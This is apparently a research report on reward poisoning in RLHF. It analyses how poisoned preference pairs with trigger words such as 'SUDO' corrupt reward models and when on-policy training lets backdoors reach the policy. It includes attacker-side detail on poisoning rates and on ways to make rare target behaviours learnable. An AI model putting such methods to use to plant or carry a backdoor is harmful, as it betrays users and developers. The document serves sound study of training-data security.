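# Can on-policy training learn a poisoned reward that the model rarely triggers?

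## How a corrupted reward reaches a model, and where the trigger can sit

In reward poisoning, an attacker corrupts the signal that scores a machine-learning model's outputs during training, so that training reinforces a behavior the developer does not want. Language models are exposed to this attack because the last stage of their training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical score, and training shifts the model toward the outputs that scored well. The scores often come from human judgments that developers bought from contractors or took from a public dataset, so an attacker who contributes some of those judgments can skew the scores.

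A corrupted reward may still leave the model unchanged. Much of the reinforcement learning that developers apply to language models is on-policy, which means that it updates the model only on outputs the model has just sampled. A reward for something the model never produces therefore has no effect. How much this protects the model when the rewarded behavior is rare, and how easily an attacker can make that behavior more common, are in dispute.

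In this report, the policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The starting policy is that model when reinforcement learning begins. A rollout is an output that the policy samples during training and that then receives a score.

### From human preferences to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard route by which a reward reaches a model, which OpenAI used to build its InstructGPT models. Contractors first wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked four to nine model outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. In the last step, the fine-tuned model (the policy) answered more prompts, the reward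 model scored the answers without any human looking at them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to score higher.

This sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one part of post-training, which also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Verifiable rewards suit tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer and no learned model of human preferences is needed.

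The reward model is where most of the attacks in this literature enter. It takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Its training data are preference pairs: a prompt, an output y⁺ that the annotator preferred and an output y⁻ that the annotator rejected. Training minimizes

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred output's score pulls ahead of the rejected one's. Nothing in it records why the annotator chose as they did. If an attacker's pairs keep placing outputs with a certain property on the winning side, giving that property a higher score is an easy way to fit them, and the result is a poisoned reward feature: a property of the prompt, the output or both that the reward wrongly pays for. The share of the dataset that the attacker controls is the poisoning rate.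 What the attacker wants the finished policy to do is the target behavior.

Flaws in a reward model can reach the policy without an attacker. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave reward models pairs of similar-looking instructions and tested whether the models scored each instruction's own answer above the other's. The models did so 53.6% of the time, close to chance, compared with an estimated 82.8% for people. Policies trained against a more consistent reward model gave more useful answers.

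The reinforcement learning step maximizes the average of r(x, y) over the policy's own outputs, minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the starting policy's. A larger β keeps the two distributions closer together.

### Whose outputs each method learns from

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the GRPO algorithm, describes the common post-training methods with one formula. Each method computes the change to the model's parameters that would make an output more likely, then multiplies that change by a coefficient. A negative coefficient makes the output less likely instead. The methods differ in how they set the coefficient and in where the output comes from, which matters more here.

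Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) learns from outputs in a fixed dataset, typically ones that people wrote or selected. The coefficient is always 1, so training makes every example more likely. An attacker who slips an example into the data therefore chooses the exact text the model will imitate.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which also learns from a fixed dataset, in this case one of preference pairs. DPO trains the policy without a separate reward model, by directly raising the probability of each preferred output relative to the rejected one. The pairs ideally come from the starting policy, but developers like to reuse public datasets that other models generated. The policy samples nothing during training.

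Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns from the policy's own rollouts. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes alternating between sampling a batch of data and updating the policy over several passes through that batch. For language models, another network, the value function, estimates the expected score. The updates make a rollout more likely if it scores above the estimate and less likely if it scores below.

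Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also learns from the policy's own rollouts, but it doesn't use a value function. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, 64 of them in the *DeepSeekMath* runs, and sets each output's coefficient to its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The scores can come from a learned reward model, as they did in those runs, or from a rule that checks answers. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, call GRPO essentially robust to poisoned preference data, but they mean only the rule-based version. With a learned reward model, poisoned pairs can affect training through that model, as they can under PPO.

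Best-of-n training samples n outputs per prompt from the policy, keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, and runs SFT on those outputs. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used 32 samples per prompt and repeated this cycle three times. Each cycle trains the policy on its own outputs but samples them before SFT begins, so the method is fully on-policy only at the start of each cycle's SFT.

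In PPO, GRPO and best-of-n, the reward can directly raise or lower the probability of only the outputs that the policy sampled. Because the model produces all outputs with the same parameters, making one more likely also shifts others that resemble it, so a behavior the policy picked up on some prompts can spread to new ones. But the corrupted score enters the calculation only through the sampled outputs. Shen and colleagues' claim that the reward function "inevitably dictates the behavior" of the resulting chatbot therefore holds only for the kinds of output the policy samples. A flaw in how the reward model scores other outputs does not affect training.

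It is easy to credit the KL penalty with this protection, and that would be a mistake. Rafailov and colleagues restate a known result about which policy would be optimal if training could find it:

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the starting policy and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that the corrupted reward pays one extra point for some behavior, that all other outputs score the same, and that β is 0.1. The formula multiplies the weight of that behavior by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the starting policy shows the behavior once in a million outputs, the optimal policy shows it in about 2% of them. Yet a starting policy that samples 100,000 outputs has roughly a nine-in-ten chance of never producing the behavior even once, and in that case no update rewards it. The objective favors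 the rare behavior strongly. Sampling is what stands in the way.

DPO has no such gate, because the preference pairs supply the text. In one of Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, reversing the preference in 2% of the DPO pairs, with no other poisoned data, gave a small model (Qwen3 1.7B) an attack success rate of 100%. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the trained model shows the target behavior.

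### Triggers in the prompt and features in the output

Discussions of "rare triggers" tend to run together two attacks that place quite different demands on the policy.

The trigger can sit in the prompt, where a secret word or pattern switches the corrupted reward on. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes a backdoor of this kind, in which the word is meant to unlock harmful answers. Because the trigger is already in the prompt, the policy has to produce only the rewarded behavior, in this case compliance with a harmful request. Whoever assembles the training prompts determines how often the trigger appears during training.

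So it matters whether the prompts in the preference data are reused in the reinforcement learning step. Rando and Tramèr assume that they are, following an earlier Anthropic pipeline, and describe the assumption as crucial. Ouyang and colleagues drew the reward model's prompts from both customers and contractors, but took all of the roughly 31,000 PPO prompts from customers. A contractor who wrote a trigger into the reward model's prompts would not have carried it into PPO that way. A malicious customer could have submitted triggered prompts, but the team capped each account at 200 prompts, about 0.6% of the PPO set, and customers did not label anything. An attacker would have needed to influence both the labels and the PPO prompts. Even if the reward model is thoroughly corrupted, the corruption will not affect PPO unless some of the PPO prompts contain the trigger.

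In the other attack, the reward is for an output-side feature, which the policy must produce itself. The feature might be length, a favorable mention of a company (the kind of target in Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments) or a secret string. The attacker no longer has to place anything in the reinforcement learning prompts, because an answer to any prompt can earn the reward. But the policy has to produce the feature first, and how often it does so depends on the feature. Answers in any batch vary in length, so a reward for length can affect training from the first update. A company's name might appear occasionally, while a long random string will practically never appear.

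A trigger can therefore be rare in deployment or rare in training. A secret word that no ordinary user would type is rare in deployment, but an attacker may have put it into one training prompt in twenty. A secret string that the policy has to write itself is rare in on-policy training, because the policy seldom writes it and so is seldom rewarded for it. Evidence that a model learned the secret word is therefore only weak evidence that it would learn the string. A reward can also require both a trigger in the prompt and an unusual output, in which case both difficulties apply.

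### The hit rate

Both cases fit one short formula. Call the share of training rollouts that earn the corrupted reward the hit rate. Then

hit rate = share of prompts carrying the trigger × probability of the target behavior given such a prompt.

Suppose 5% of the training prompts carry the trigger, and the starting policy complies with 10% of those prompts. The hit rate is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or about five rollouts in a batch of 1,024. If the poisoned reward depends only on a feature of the output, the first factor is 1, and the hit rate is how often the policy produces that feature. The formula assumes that the reward model rewards the behavior every time it occurs. If the reward model has only partly learned the backdoor, it rewards the behavior less reliably, and the hit rate is lower.

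The first factor is constant as long as the mix of prompts is, but the second rises during training because each update that reinforces the behavior makes it more common in the next batch. In the example, the hit rate could climb from 0.5% to a maximum of 5%, reached when the policy complies with every triggered prompt. A hit rate measured before training therefore describes only the starting policy.

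An attacker's prospects depend on both the trigger rate and the compliance rate, so a defender who knows only their product can't fully judge the risk. With GRPO and 64 outputs per prompt, the same 0.5% hit rate can lead to different results. If 5% of prompts are triggered and the policy complies 10% of the time, each triggered prompt yields six or seven hits on average, which stand out clearly from the rest of the group. If the trigger is instead an output-side feature that appears in 0.5% of all outputs, about 73% of groups contain no hit, and most of the others contain just one. If 0.5% of prompts carry the trigger and the policy already complies with all of them, every output in a triggered group gets the same bonus, and subtracting the group mean cancels it, leaving no bonus for the policy to learn from.

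Researchers disagree about how well a model is protected from a corrupted reward if it rarely produces the trigger. One view is that sampling protects a model from rare triggers, based on Rando and Tramèr's finding that a backdoor is hard to transfer from the reward model to the policy. Another is that this protection hardly matters, because an attacker can choose to reward something the model already does, as Baumgärtner and colleagues did with mentions of well-known companies and groups. A third view, which Sanderson and colleagues' results support, is that an attacker can first make a rare behavior more likely, for instance with poisoned fine-tuning data, and then let the corrupted reward reinforce it.

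## How often a behavior must appear before training can learn it

All three views depend on the same arithmetic. Let p be the probability that a rollout shows the target behavior, and b the bonus that the corrupted reward adds when it does. Assume for now that an output that only comes close to the behavior gets none of the bonus. The policy then has to keep producing the complete behavior by chance until the small effects of single updates add up.

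### Counting hits

While the policy stays as it is, N rollouts contain at least one hit with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ,

because (1 − p)ᴺ is the chance that all of them miss. GRPO requires slightly more, namely a group that contains both hits and misses. For a group of G outputs, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ.

A run of 100,000 prompts with 8 rollouts each produces 800,000 rollouts. The table shows what that run would contain if the starting policy generated every rollout.

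| Probability p | Expected hits | Chance of at least one hit | Expected groups with both hits and misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40,000 | practically certain | about 33,700 |
| 0.001 | 800 | practically certain | about 797 |
| 0.000001 | 0.8 | 55% | 0.8 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | less than one in a billion | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The bottom row shows a string of five tokens (words or word fragments). The policy picks each token with probability 0.001 once the earlier ones are in place, so the whole string has probability 10⁻¹⁵. The first hit would take 10¹⁵ rollouts on average, or 1.25 billion runs of this size. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the same effect in reasoning problems: the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with its length.

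Length alone does not make an output rare. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) used a 14-word movie quote as its target, and the unmodified Qwen2-7B model wrote it in 3.52% of samples. Once a model has begun a familiar quote, the remaining words are likely to follow, whereas every token in a random string is as improbable as the first.

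If the trigger appears in 5% of the prompts, only 40,000 of the run's 800,000 rollouts can earn the poisoned reward. At a compliance rate of one in a thousand, the run then produces 40 rewarded rollouts, compared with 800 if every prompt contained the trigger.

The last term of the group formula matters only late in training. A policy that shows the behavior in 95% of rollouts produces as many mixed groups as one that shows it in 5%, about a third of all groups. Under GRPO, the training signal therefore weakens again as the attack nears completion.

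### From the first hit to a learned behavior

We can see how fast training reinforces the target behavior by reducing the policy's choice to two outcomes: the target behavior, with reward b, and everything else, with reward 0. The target behavior has probability p = σ(θ), where θ is a number called a logit and σ is the same squeezing function as in the reward model's loss. The average reward is b·p, and its gradient, the rate at which it rises with θ, is b·p(1 − p). Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the general form for any number of outputs: the gradient for an output's logit is the output's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. For the target behavior, that is p × (b − b·p), which equals b·p(1 − p).

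Training raises θ in proportion to this gradient. But p itself responds to θ at the rate p(1 − p), so the factor enters twice:

dp/dt = b · p²(1 − p)²,

where t is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. A behavior that is ten times rarer yields a tenth of the hits, and each hit moves its probability about a tenth as far. Adding up the time from a starting probability p to one half gives

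(1/b) · [1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p)].

The wait is about 25/b when p starts at 0.05, about 1,000/b when it starts at 0.001, and about a million/b when it starts at 0.000001. When p is small, the 1/p term is much larger than the others, so nearly all of the wait passes while the behavior is still rare. Starting from one in a million, half of the total time is spent reaching two in a million, and only about a thousandth is spent going from one in a thousand to one half.

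While p is small, each hit raises θ by about the same amount, so doubling p takes about the same number of hits, h, from any starting point. Rarer behaviors need more rollouts to produce those hits, and reaching one half from a starting probability p takes roughly 1.4·h/p rollouts. If h is 50, for illustration, a behavior that starts at one in a thousand needs about 72,000 rollouts and reaches one half early in the run of 800,000. A behavior that starts at one in a million needs 72 million rollouts, or 90 such runs, even though a single run has a better-than-even chance of containing a hit. The lowest starting probability that the run could bring to one half is about one in 11,000, or about one in 1,100 if h is 500. There is therefore no universal frequency below which a behavior is safe from reinforcement, because the limit depends on the length of the run and on how far each hit moves the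 policy.

The derivation is idealized in two ways. First, it uses exact gradients, which average over every possible output, including those the policy has never sampled. A gradient estimated from rollouts has the same average but varies from batch to batch. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that in REINFORCE, the basic algorithm on which PPO and GRPO build, the estimated gradient for a reward of 0 or 1 is zero unless the batch contains a success. Second, the derivation gives the behavior its own logit. In a real model all outputs share parameters, so training on other outputs can raise or lower p before the policy first samples the behavior.

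Experiments on small networks show the slow start even with exact gradients. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved that the expected gradient for a prompt approaches zero as the standard deviation of the model's rewards on that prompt approaches zero, even if the average reward is poor. For the two-outcome policy, that standard deviation is b√(p(1 − p)), which is tiny when the behavior is rare. They also showed that, in a simplified linear model, reinforcement learning takes time at least on the order of one over the standard deviation squared. With b = 1, this minimum is again about 1/p. Supervised fine-tuning takes time only on the order of the logarithm of one over the standard deviation.

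To separate this effect from a failure to explore, Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with so few possible labels that they could calculate the gradient exactly. They first trained small networks to spread their answers over several labels per example, then rewarded only one label per example. For some examples, the rewarded label was not one the network had learned. Reinforcement learning could not reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum.

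PPO has the same weakness, because at the start of each iteration its gradient equals the plain policy gradient. Razin and colleagues tried the usual adjustments (higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for more varied outputs) on NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset where many prompts had a near-zero spread of rewards. None beat the default setting's training reward of 0.10, but supervised fine-tuning beforehand raised it to 0.54. The experiments used models that are small by current standards (GPT-2 and T5-base) and rewards that did not come from human preferences.

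The length of the slow start depends on the update rule. A natural-gradient update divides the gradient by p(1 − p), so θ rises at a constant rate b, and the time to go from p to one half falls to ln((1 − p)/p)/b. This time is 2.9/b when p starts at 0.05 and only 13.8/b when it starts at one in a million. A natural gradient estimated from rollouts is still zero if none of them contains the behavior.

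GRPO's normalization helps much less. If one of the eight outputs in a group is a hit and the other seven have equal scores, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the hit a coefficient of √7, or about 2.6, regardless of b. While p is small, the time to one half is therefore about 1/(2.6p), which is still proportional to 1/p.

Best-of-n training can make a rare behavior common much faster, because it follows sampling with supervised fine-tuning on the selected outputs. Assume that the reward model always selects an output with the behavior when there is one, and that the fine-tuned policy then shows the behavior as often as the selected outputs did. With 32 samples per prompt, as in Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments, a behavior that starts in one of every thousand outputs makes up 3% of the selected outputs in the first cycle and 64% in the second. Each cycle can multiply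 the frequency of a rare behavior by up to 32, but the behavior must appear in some of the first cycle's samples.

Clay and colleagues' movie-quote experiment is the most direct test of how a behavior's starting probability affects learning in language models. Apart from a length penalty, the reward depended only on whether the model produced the complete quote.

| Model | Before training | After training |
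|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% |

Clay and colleagues estimated each figure from 10,000 samples. Qwen2-7B's rate stayed on a plateau for about 40 training steps, then rose quickly. The paper says Qwen3-1.7B failed entirely, but its rise from 0.31% to 0.71% looks more like a slow start cut short by the end of the run. On the idealized curve, that rise takes about 183/b. Qwen2-7B's climb from 0.48% to 10% takes about 205/b, which is 94% of the time needed to reach 50%. Similar amounts of training could therefore have produced both results.

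Two models are too few to confirm the curve, and the starting probability alone does not determine the outcome. Clay and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a competition mathematics problem, again with an all-or-nothing reward. Its success rate started at 3.92%, slightly above Qwen2-7B's starting rate for the quote, but reached only 10.2%. Each figure comes from only 128 samples, but the gap between 10.2% and 99.9% is far too large to be sampling error.

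### When another output crowds the behavior out

So far, every output without the target behavior has earned the same reward. In practice, the legitimate part of the reward also favors some of these outputs over others, and a favored output can gain probability at the target behavior's expense. Probabilities add up to 1, so an output loses probability whenever its logit rises more slowly than the probability-weighted average, even if its reward is above average. The logit of a common, fairly good answer rises quickly because the policy samples it often, so a rare answer with a higher reward can lose probability.

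Mei and colleagues illustrate this with three outputs that earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the policy started with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, training converged quickly on the best output. Their example of a bad start is 1%, 5% and 94%, which only swaps the probabilities of the two good outputs.

Huang and colleagues constructed a case in which the starting policy produces the best output at least one time in six, and proved that REINFORCE still makes that output exponentially rare at first. The average reward rises throughout. Recovery takes exponentially many updates, even with exact gradients. A KL penalty toward the starting policy does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to let training reach a near-optimal policy is also too weak to stop the decline.

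A poisoned behavior can therefore be common at the start, have the highest reward and still fade before training reinforces it. But Huang and colleagues designed their case to be hard, and they also found a way to prevent the fading. If training periodically resets the KL penalty's reference point to the current policy, the penalty can be strong enough to keep the best output from becoming rare while the policy continues to improve. Some developers, including DeepSeek, already do this for other reasons, so a defender can't rely on the poisoned behavior fading.

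### Why a larger bonus does not help discovery

Under plain policy gradient, doubling the bonus b halves the training time needed for the behavior's probability to reach one half. A larger bonus speeds up training only once the model produces the behavior, so an attacker can't use it to shorten the wait for a rare behavior to first appear.

The KL-regularized objective makes the problem look easier than it is. By the formula given earlier, its optimal policy shows the behavior half of the time once

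b/β = ln((1 − p)/p).

The right-hand side is about 13.8 for a one-in-a-million behavior and about 34.5 for the five-token string. If the KL penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, the required bonuses are 1.38 and 3.45 points. Under this objective, a behavior that is a billion times rarer needs a bonus only two and a half times as large.

However, the string has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in the run of 800,000 rollouts, whether the bonus is 3.45 points or 3,450. Training will therefore almost certainly produce a policy that never writes the string, even though the optimal policy writes it in half of its outputs.

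Theory that assumes exact optimization doesn't account for how long on-policy training must wait to sample a rare behavior. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculate how many poisoned preference pairs an attacker needs to steer a learner to a chosen policy. Their RLHF learner fits a reward model to the pairs, then adopts the exact optimum of the KL-regularized objective without sampling. One of their upper bounds on the number of pairs grows with roughly the square of the KL divergence between the target policy and the starting policy. If the target policy almost always shows a behavior that starts with probability p, that divergence is about ln(1/p). Lowering p from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁵ therefore raises the bound about sixfold if its other terms stay the same, but it multiplies the expected number of rollouts before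 the behavior first appears by a billion.

Their comparison of RLHF with DPO also depends on this assumption. They conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target policy gets farther from the starting policy. With a real sampler, DPO can instead be the more susceptible of the two, because it doesn't have to sample the distant behavior before learning it. Their bounds measure how much data it takes to corrupt the objective, but an attacker on an on-policy method also has to get the policy to reach the corrupted optimum.

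### Whether a better search could find the behavior

PPO and GRPO explore passively. They rely on ordinary sampling to find good outputs and do not seek out unfamiliar ones. A more deliberate search might find a rare behavior sooner. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) studied how much such a search could help when an algorithm can explore only by sampling from the model.

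Their central quantity is the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of an output's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the starting policy. Informally, this is the number of outputs an algorithm must draw from the starting policy before a high reward appears by chance. If the optimal policy writes the five-token string half the time, its ratio is 0.5/10⁻¹⁵, or 5 × 10¹⁴. Huang and colleagues use a simpler version, the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the probability of an optimal output.

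Foster and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any such algorithm must draw a number of samples of at least the order of

min{coverage coefficient, exp(R/β)},

where R is the largest possible reward, unless it scores a large share of all possible outputs. In the proof, a single rewarding output is hidden among many. An algorithm can search blindly through the model's possible parameter settings until one of them makes that output likely, or it can keep drawing from the starting policy until the output appears. The exponential term covers small rewards, for which even the optimal policy would show the output only slightly more often than the starting policy does. Raising the bonus raises that term, so a larger bonus brings no saving here either.

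Deliberate exploration, in which an algorithm favors informative outputs, can reduce the number of outputs that have to be scored, which saves work when people do the scoring. It can't reduce the number of samples below the bound. The bound applies to hard cases in a simplified class of models, so it doesn't show that every rare behavior takes this many samples to find. But it does suggest that replacing PPO or GRPO with a better algorithm would not by itself make a well-hidden string learnable.

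Partial credit is much more likely to make a rare behavior learnable. Foster and colleagues show that, under further assumptions about the model, an algorithm that explores token by token depends on the coverage of single tokens instead of whole outputs. For the five-token string, that replaces a factor of about 10¹⁵ with one of about 1,000. A corrupted reward that also rewarded the first correct token alone would be triggered about 800 times in the run of 800,000 rollouts. Once training had made that token common, the reward for the second could take effect.

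Clay and colleagues found that partial credit helped in both of their tasks. They replaced the all-or-nothing reward for the quote with one based on edit distance, which counts how many changes would turn the output into the target. Qwen3-1.7B then wrote the exact quote almost 50% of the time, up from 10%. On the mathematics problem, they rewarded correct intermediate steps, and the success rate reached 92.2% instead of 10.2%. But when they had first trained the model away from the correct answer, it never solved the problem, even though its average reward climbed to about 0.6 with partial credit.

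A poisoned reward model could give partial credit even if the attacker did not plan it. Because the model returns a graded score, it may rate an output that resembles the target behavior above one that does not. In that case, early learning depends on the probability of the easiest rewarded step, which can be many orders of magnitude higher than the probability of the complete behavior.

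## The case that sampling shields a model from rare triggers

The argument that sampling shields a model from rare triggers is that an annotator who poisons preference data can control which outputs the reward model scores highly, but not what the policy writes. If the policy rarely produces anything that earns the corrupted reward, the many rollouts that earn only the legitimate reward will largely determine how it behaves.

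Rando and Tramèr expected RLHF to be harder to poison than supervised fine-tuning, partly because "the adversary cannot choose the model generations in the finetuning phase". Their results seem to support this. Poisoning 0.5% of the preference pairs was enough to corrupt the reward model, but the policy learned the backdoor only when about 5% were poisoned.

### A corrupted reward model and an unaffected policy

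Rando and Tramèr simulated the malicious annotator with Anthropic's public harmlessness data, about 42,500 pairs of responses in which a person had marked the less harmful response as preferred. In a random subset, they added the trigger word "SUDO" to the end of the prompt and swapped the labels, so that the more harmful response became the preferred one. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on preferred responses and built reward models from these fine-tuned models. They ran PPO for one pass through the prompts, always with a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

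The reward model was easy to corrupt. With the trigger added to test prompts, an unpoisoned 7B reward model scored the safe response higher in 73.3% of pairs. A model trained on data that included 212 poisoned pairs (0.5% of the total) did so in only 42.5%. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the attack. Six other triggers, including a single character and two random-looking strings, produced similar trends. However unusual a word is, it can still work as a prompt-side trigger for the reward model, because the attacker supplies all the training examples that contain it.

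Rando and Tramèr tested the finished policies on 224 prompts, with and without the trigger, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. An unpoisoned reward model then scored how harmful the answers were. The table lists the results for the 7B policy alongside two quantities that rise with the poisoning rate.

| Poisoning rate | Triggered prompts per epoch | Reward-model accuracy on triggered pairs | Backdoor reported after one epoch |
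|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 212 | 42.5% | no |
| 1% | 425 | 42.3% | no |
| 3% | 1,276 | 38.2% | no |
| 4% | 1,701 | 30.4% | no |
| 5% | 2,127 | 28.2% | yes |
| 10% | 4,253 | 27.2% | yes, stronger |

The 13B policy had the same threshold. Two changes to the procedure let the attack succeed at 3%: running PPO for two epochs, and poisoning only conversations about one topic, murder. The single-topic backdoor worked well on prompts about murder but generalized little to other kinds of harm.

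Counting hits can reproduce this pattern. Suppose that the starting policy answers 5% of triggered prompts harmfully, that each prompt yields one rollout per epoch, and that 50 hits double the probability of a harmful answer. The policy then needs about 1,800 triggered rollouts before it is as likely to comply as to refuse. One epoch at 4% provides slightly fewer than that, while one epoch at 5% and two epochs at 3% both provide more. Greedy decoding would sharpen the threshold, because a policy that gives harmful answers 30% of the time when sampled may give none when it always picks the most likely token. Nobody measured the real values, and other assumed values would fit less well, but the example shows that too few hits could explain the result.

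Rando and Tramèr's sample answers suggest how the shortage might get worse during training. The 7B policies trained with 1% and 4% poisoning gave the same stock refusal, "Please don't do this", to quite different prompts, with or without the trigger. If refusing earns a high reward on most prompts and the policy settles on one refusal early, it may stop sampling harmful answers to triggered prompts before the corrupted reward can reinforce them. Rando and Tramèr had a related worry, that training only for harmlessness might teach the policy to avoid answering at all. They added helpfulness data to a run with 3% poisoning, but the backdoor still did not take hold.

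Comparing on-policy training with supervised fine-tuning makes sampling look less protective than the threshold suggests. When Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned 7B models on the poisoned data without PPO, the backdoor did not generalize to unseen prompts, even at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. With PPO at those rates, the trigger elicited harmful answers on topics that the poisoned prompts had not covered. Corrupting the model through PPO required a higher poisoning rate than corrupting the reward model, but when the attack succeeded, the backdoor was more general than the one from supervised fine-tuning.

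### What else changes with the poisoning rate

Rando and Tramèr say that a higher poisoning rate puts more triggered prompts into PPO, "thereby helping exploration and convergence of the universal backdoor behavior", and also makes the reward model more confident. Their experiment varied both at once, so we can't tell from it how much of the threshold comes from sampling.

The reward model alone may explain the failures at the lowest rates. At 0.5%, it scored the harmful response higher in 57.5% of triggered pairs, which is close to chance. If the test pairs are representative and the score differences are similar in size, a policy that turned harmful on every triggered prompt would gain reward on some prompts and lose it on nearly as many others, and more rollouts would not change that. At 5%, the reward model scored the harmful response higher in 71.8% of triggered pairs, almost as often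 as the unpoisoned model scored the safe one higher. The policy acquired the backdoor at about the point where the reward model's preference had fully reversed.

The reward model's accuracy doesn't settle the matter, because it barely changed between the 4% and 5% poisoning rates, while the policy's behavior did change. Accuracy depends only on which response scored higher, not on the size of the difference. That difference determines how strongly PPO reinforces a harmful answer, and it also grew with the poisoning rate.

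One of Rando and Tramèr's variations comes close to separating the two causes. They simulated an attacker who poisons the pairs with the largest difference in harmfulness, as judged by a clean reward model. At 3%, this lowered the reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs to 29.0%, about what random poisoning achieved at 5%, while the share of triggered prompts stayed at 3%. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, say that this selection did not improve efficiency in the PPO setting. If that holds for the policy as well as the reward model, a reward model about as corrupt as the one that succeeded at 5% failed when fewer prompts carried the trigger. This would be the experiment's best evidence that the number or share of triggered prompts matters in its own right, although two reward models with the same accuracy can still differ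 in the size of their score differences.

The two-epoch run counts against the simplest version of the sampling explanation. Two epochs at 3% expose the policy to 2,552 triggered prompts, more than the 2,127 in one epoch at 5%, yet they produced a weaker backdoor. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poisoning rate matters more than the absolute number of poisoned prompts. A more reliable reward at 5% would explain this, but so might competition from clean prompts. The policy sees about 32 clean prompts for each triggered one at 3%, compared with 19 at 5%. The policy is rewarded for safe answers on clean prompts, and until it learns to distinguish triggered prompts, this also makes it answer them more safely. If this competition explains the result, a rare trigger is still hard to learn, but a longer run alone won't solve the attacker's problem.

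Rando and Tramèr suggest instead that RLHF tolerates poison because it already tolerates label noise. Human annotators often disagree, so a method that works on their data must cope with some wrong labels. But the labels affect PPO only through the reward model, and 212 wrong labels corrupted the reward model. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but these labels all came with the same word, so they taught the reward model the same rule. Noise tolerance might have kept the score differences small at low rates, but it does not explain why a corrupted reward model failed to corrupt the policy.

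Rando and Tramèr also poisoned the fine-tuning data, "out of simplicity", so the starting policy had already been trained on harmful answers to triggered prompts, and on more of them at higher poisoning rates. Raising the rate could therefore have made harmful answers more likely before PPO began. Their fine-tuned models showed no sign of a general backdoor without PPO, but greedy decoding would miss a rise in the probability of a harmful answer from, say, 2% to 10%. They report in a footnote that the attack also works with clean fine-tuning data, but they don't give the poisoning rate. If the threshold with clean data is much higher than 5%, the published figure understates how much protection sampling gives.

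It is also unclear whether harmful answers were rare to begin with, because Rando and Tramèr do not report how often the starting policies complied with harmful requests. PPO with an unpoisoned reward model greatly improved both models' harmlessness scores, which suggests that the starting policies often gave answers that could be improved. If the starting policies complied with, for example, one harmful request in five, the experiment tested a common behavior after an infrequent prompt and would provide little evidence about behaviors that a policy almost never shows.

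All of these thresholds also depend on Rando and Tramèr's assumption that PPO reuses the poisoned prompts. Taking the PPO prompts from another source protects the model well, but that protection does not come from sampling, since it would work just as well if the policy complied with every harmful request.

A follow-up experiment could separate these explanations by training one reward model on heavily poisoned data, fine-tuning the starting policy on clean data, and varying only the share of PPO prompts that carry the trigger. With the reward held fixed, any remaining threshold would come from how often prompts contain the trigger and the policy samples a harmful answer to them. Measuring the probability of harmful answers during training, instead of checking greedy outputs at the end, would show whether the failed runs were slowly learning the backdoor or moving away from it.

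### The same trigger without sampling

If sampling caused the 5% threshold, a method that does no sampling should have a lower one. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested such a method, DPO, on the same Anthropic data. They poisoned the data the same way, by adding a trigger to the prompt and swapping the labels, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5.

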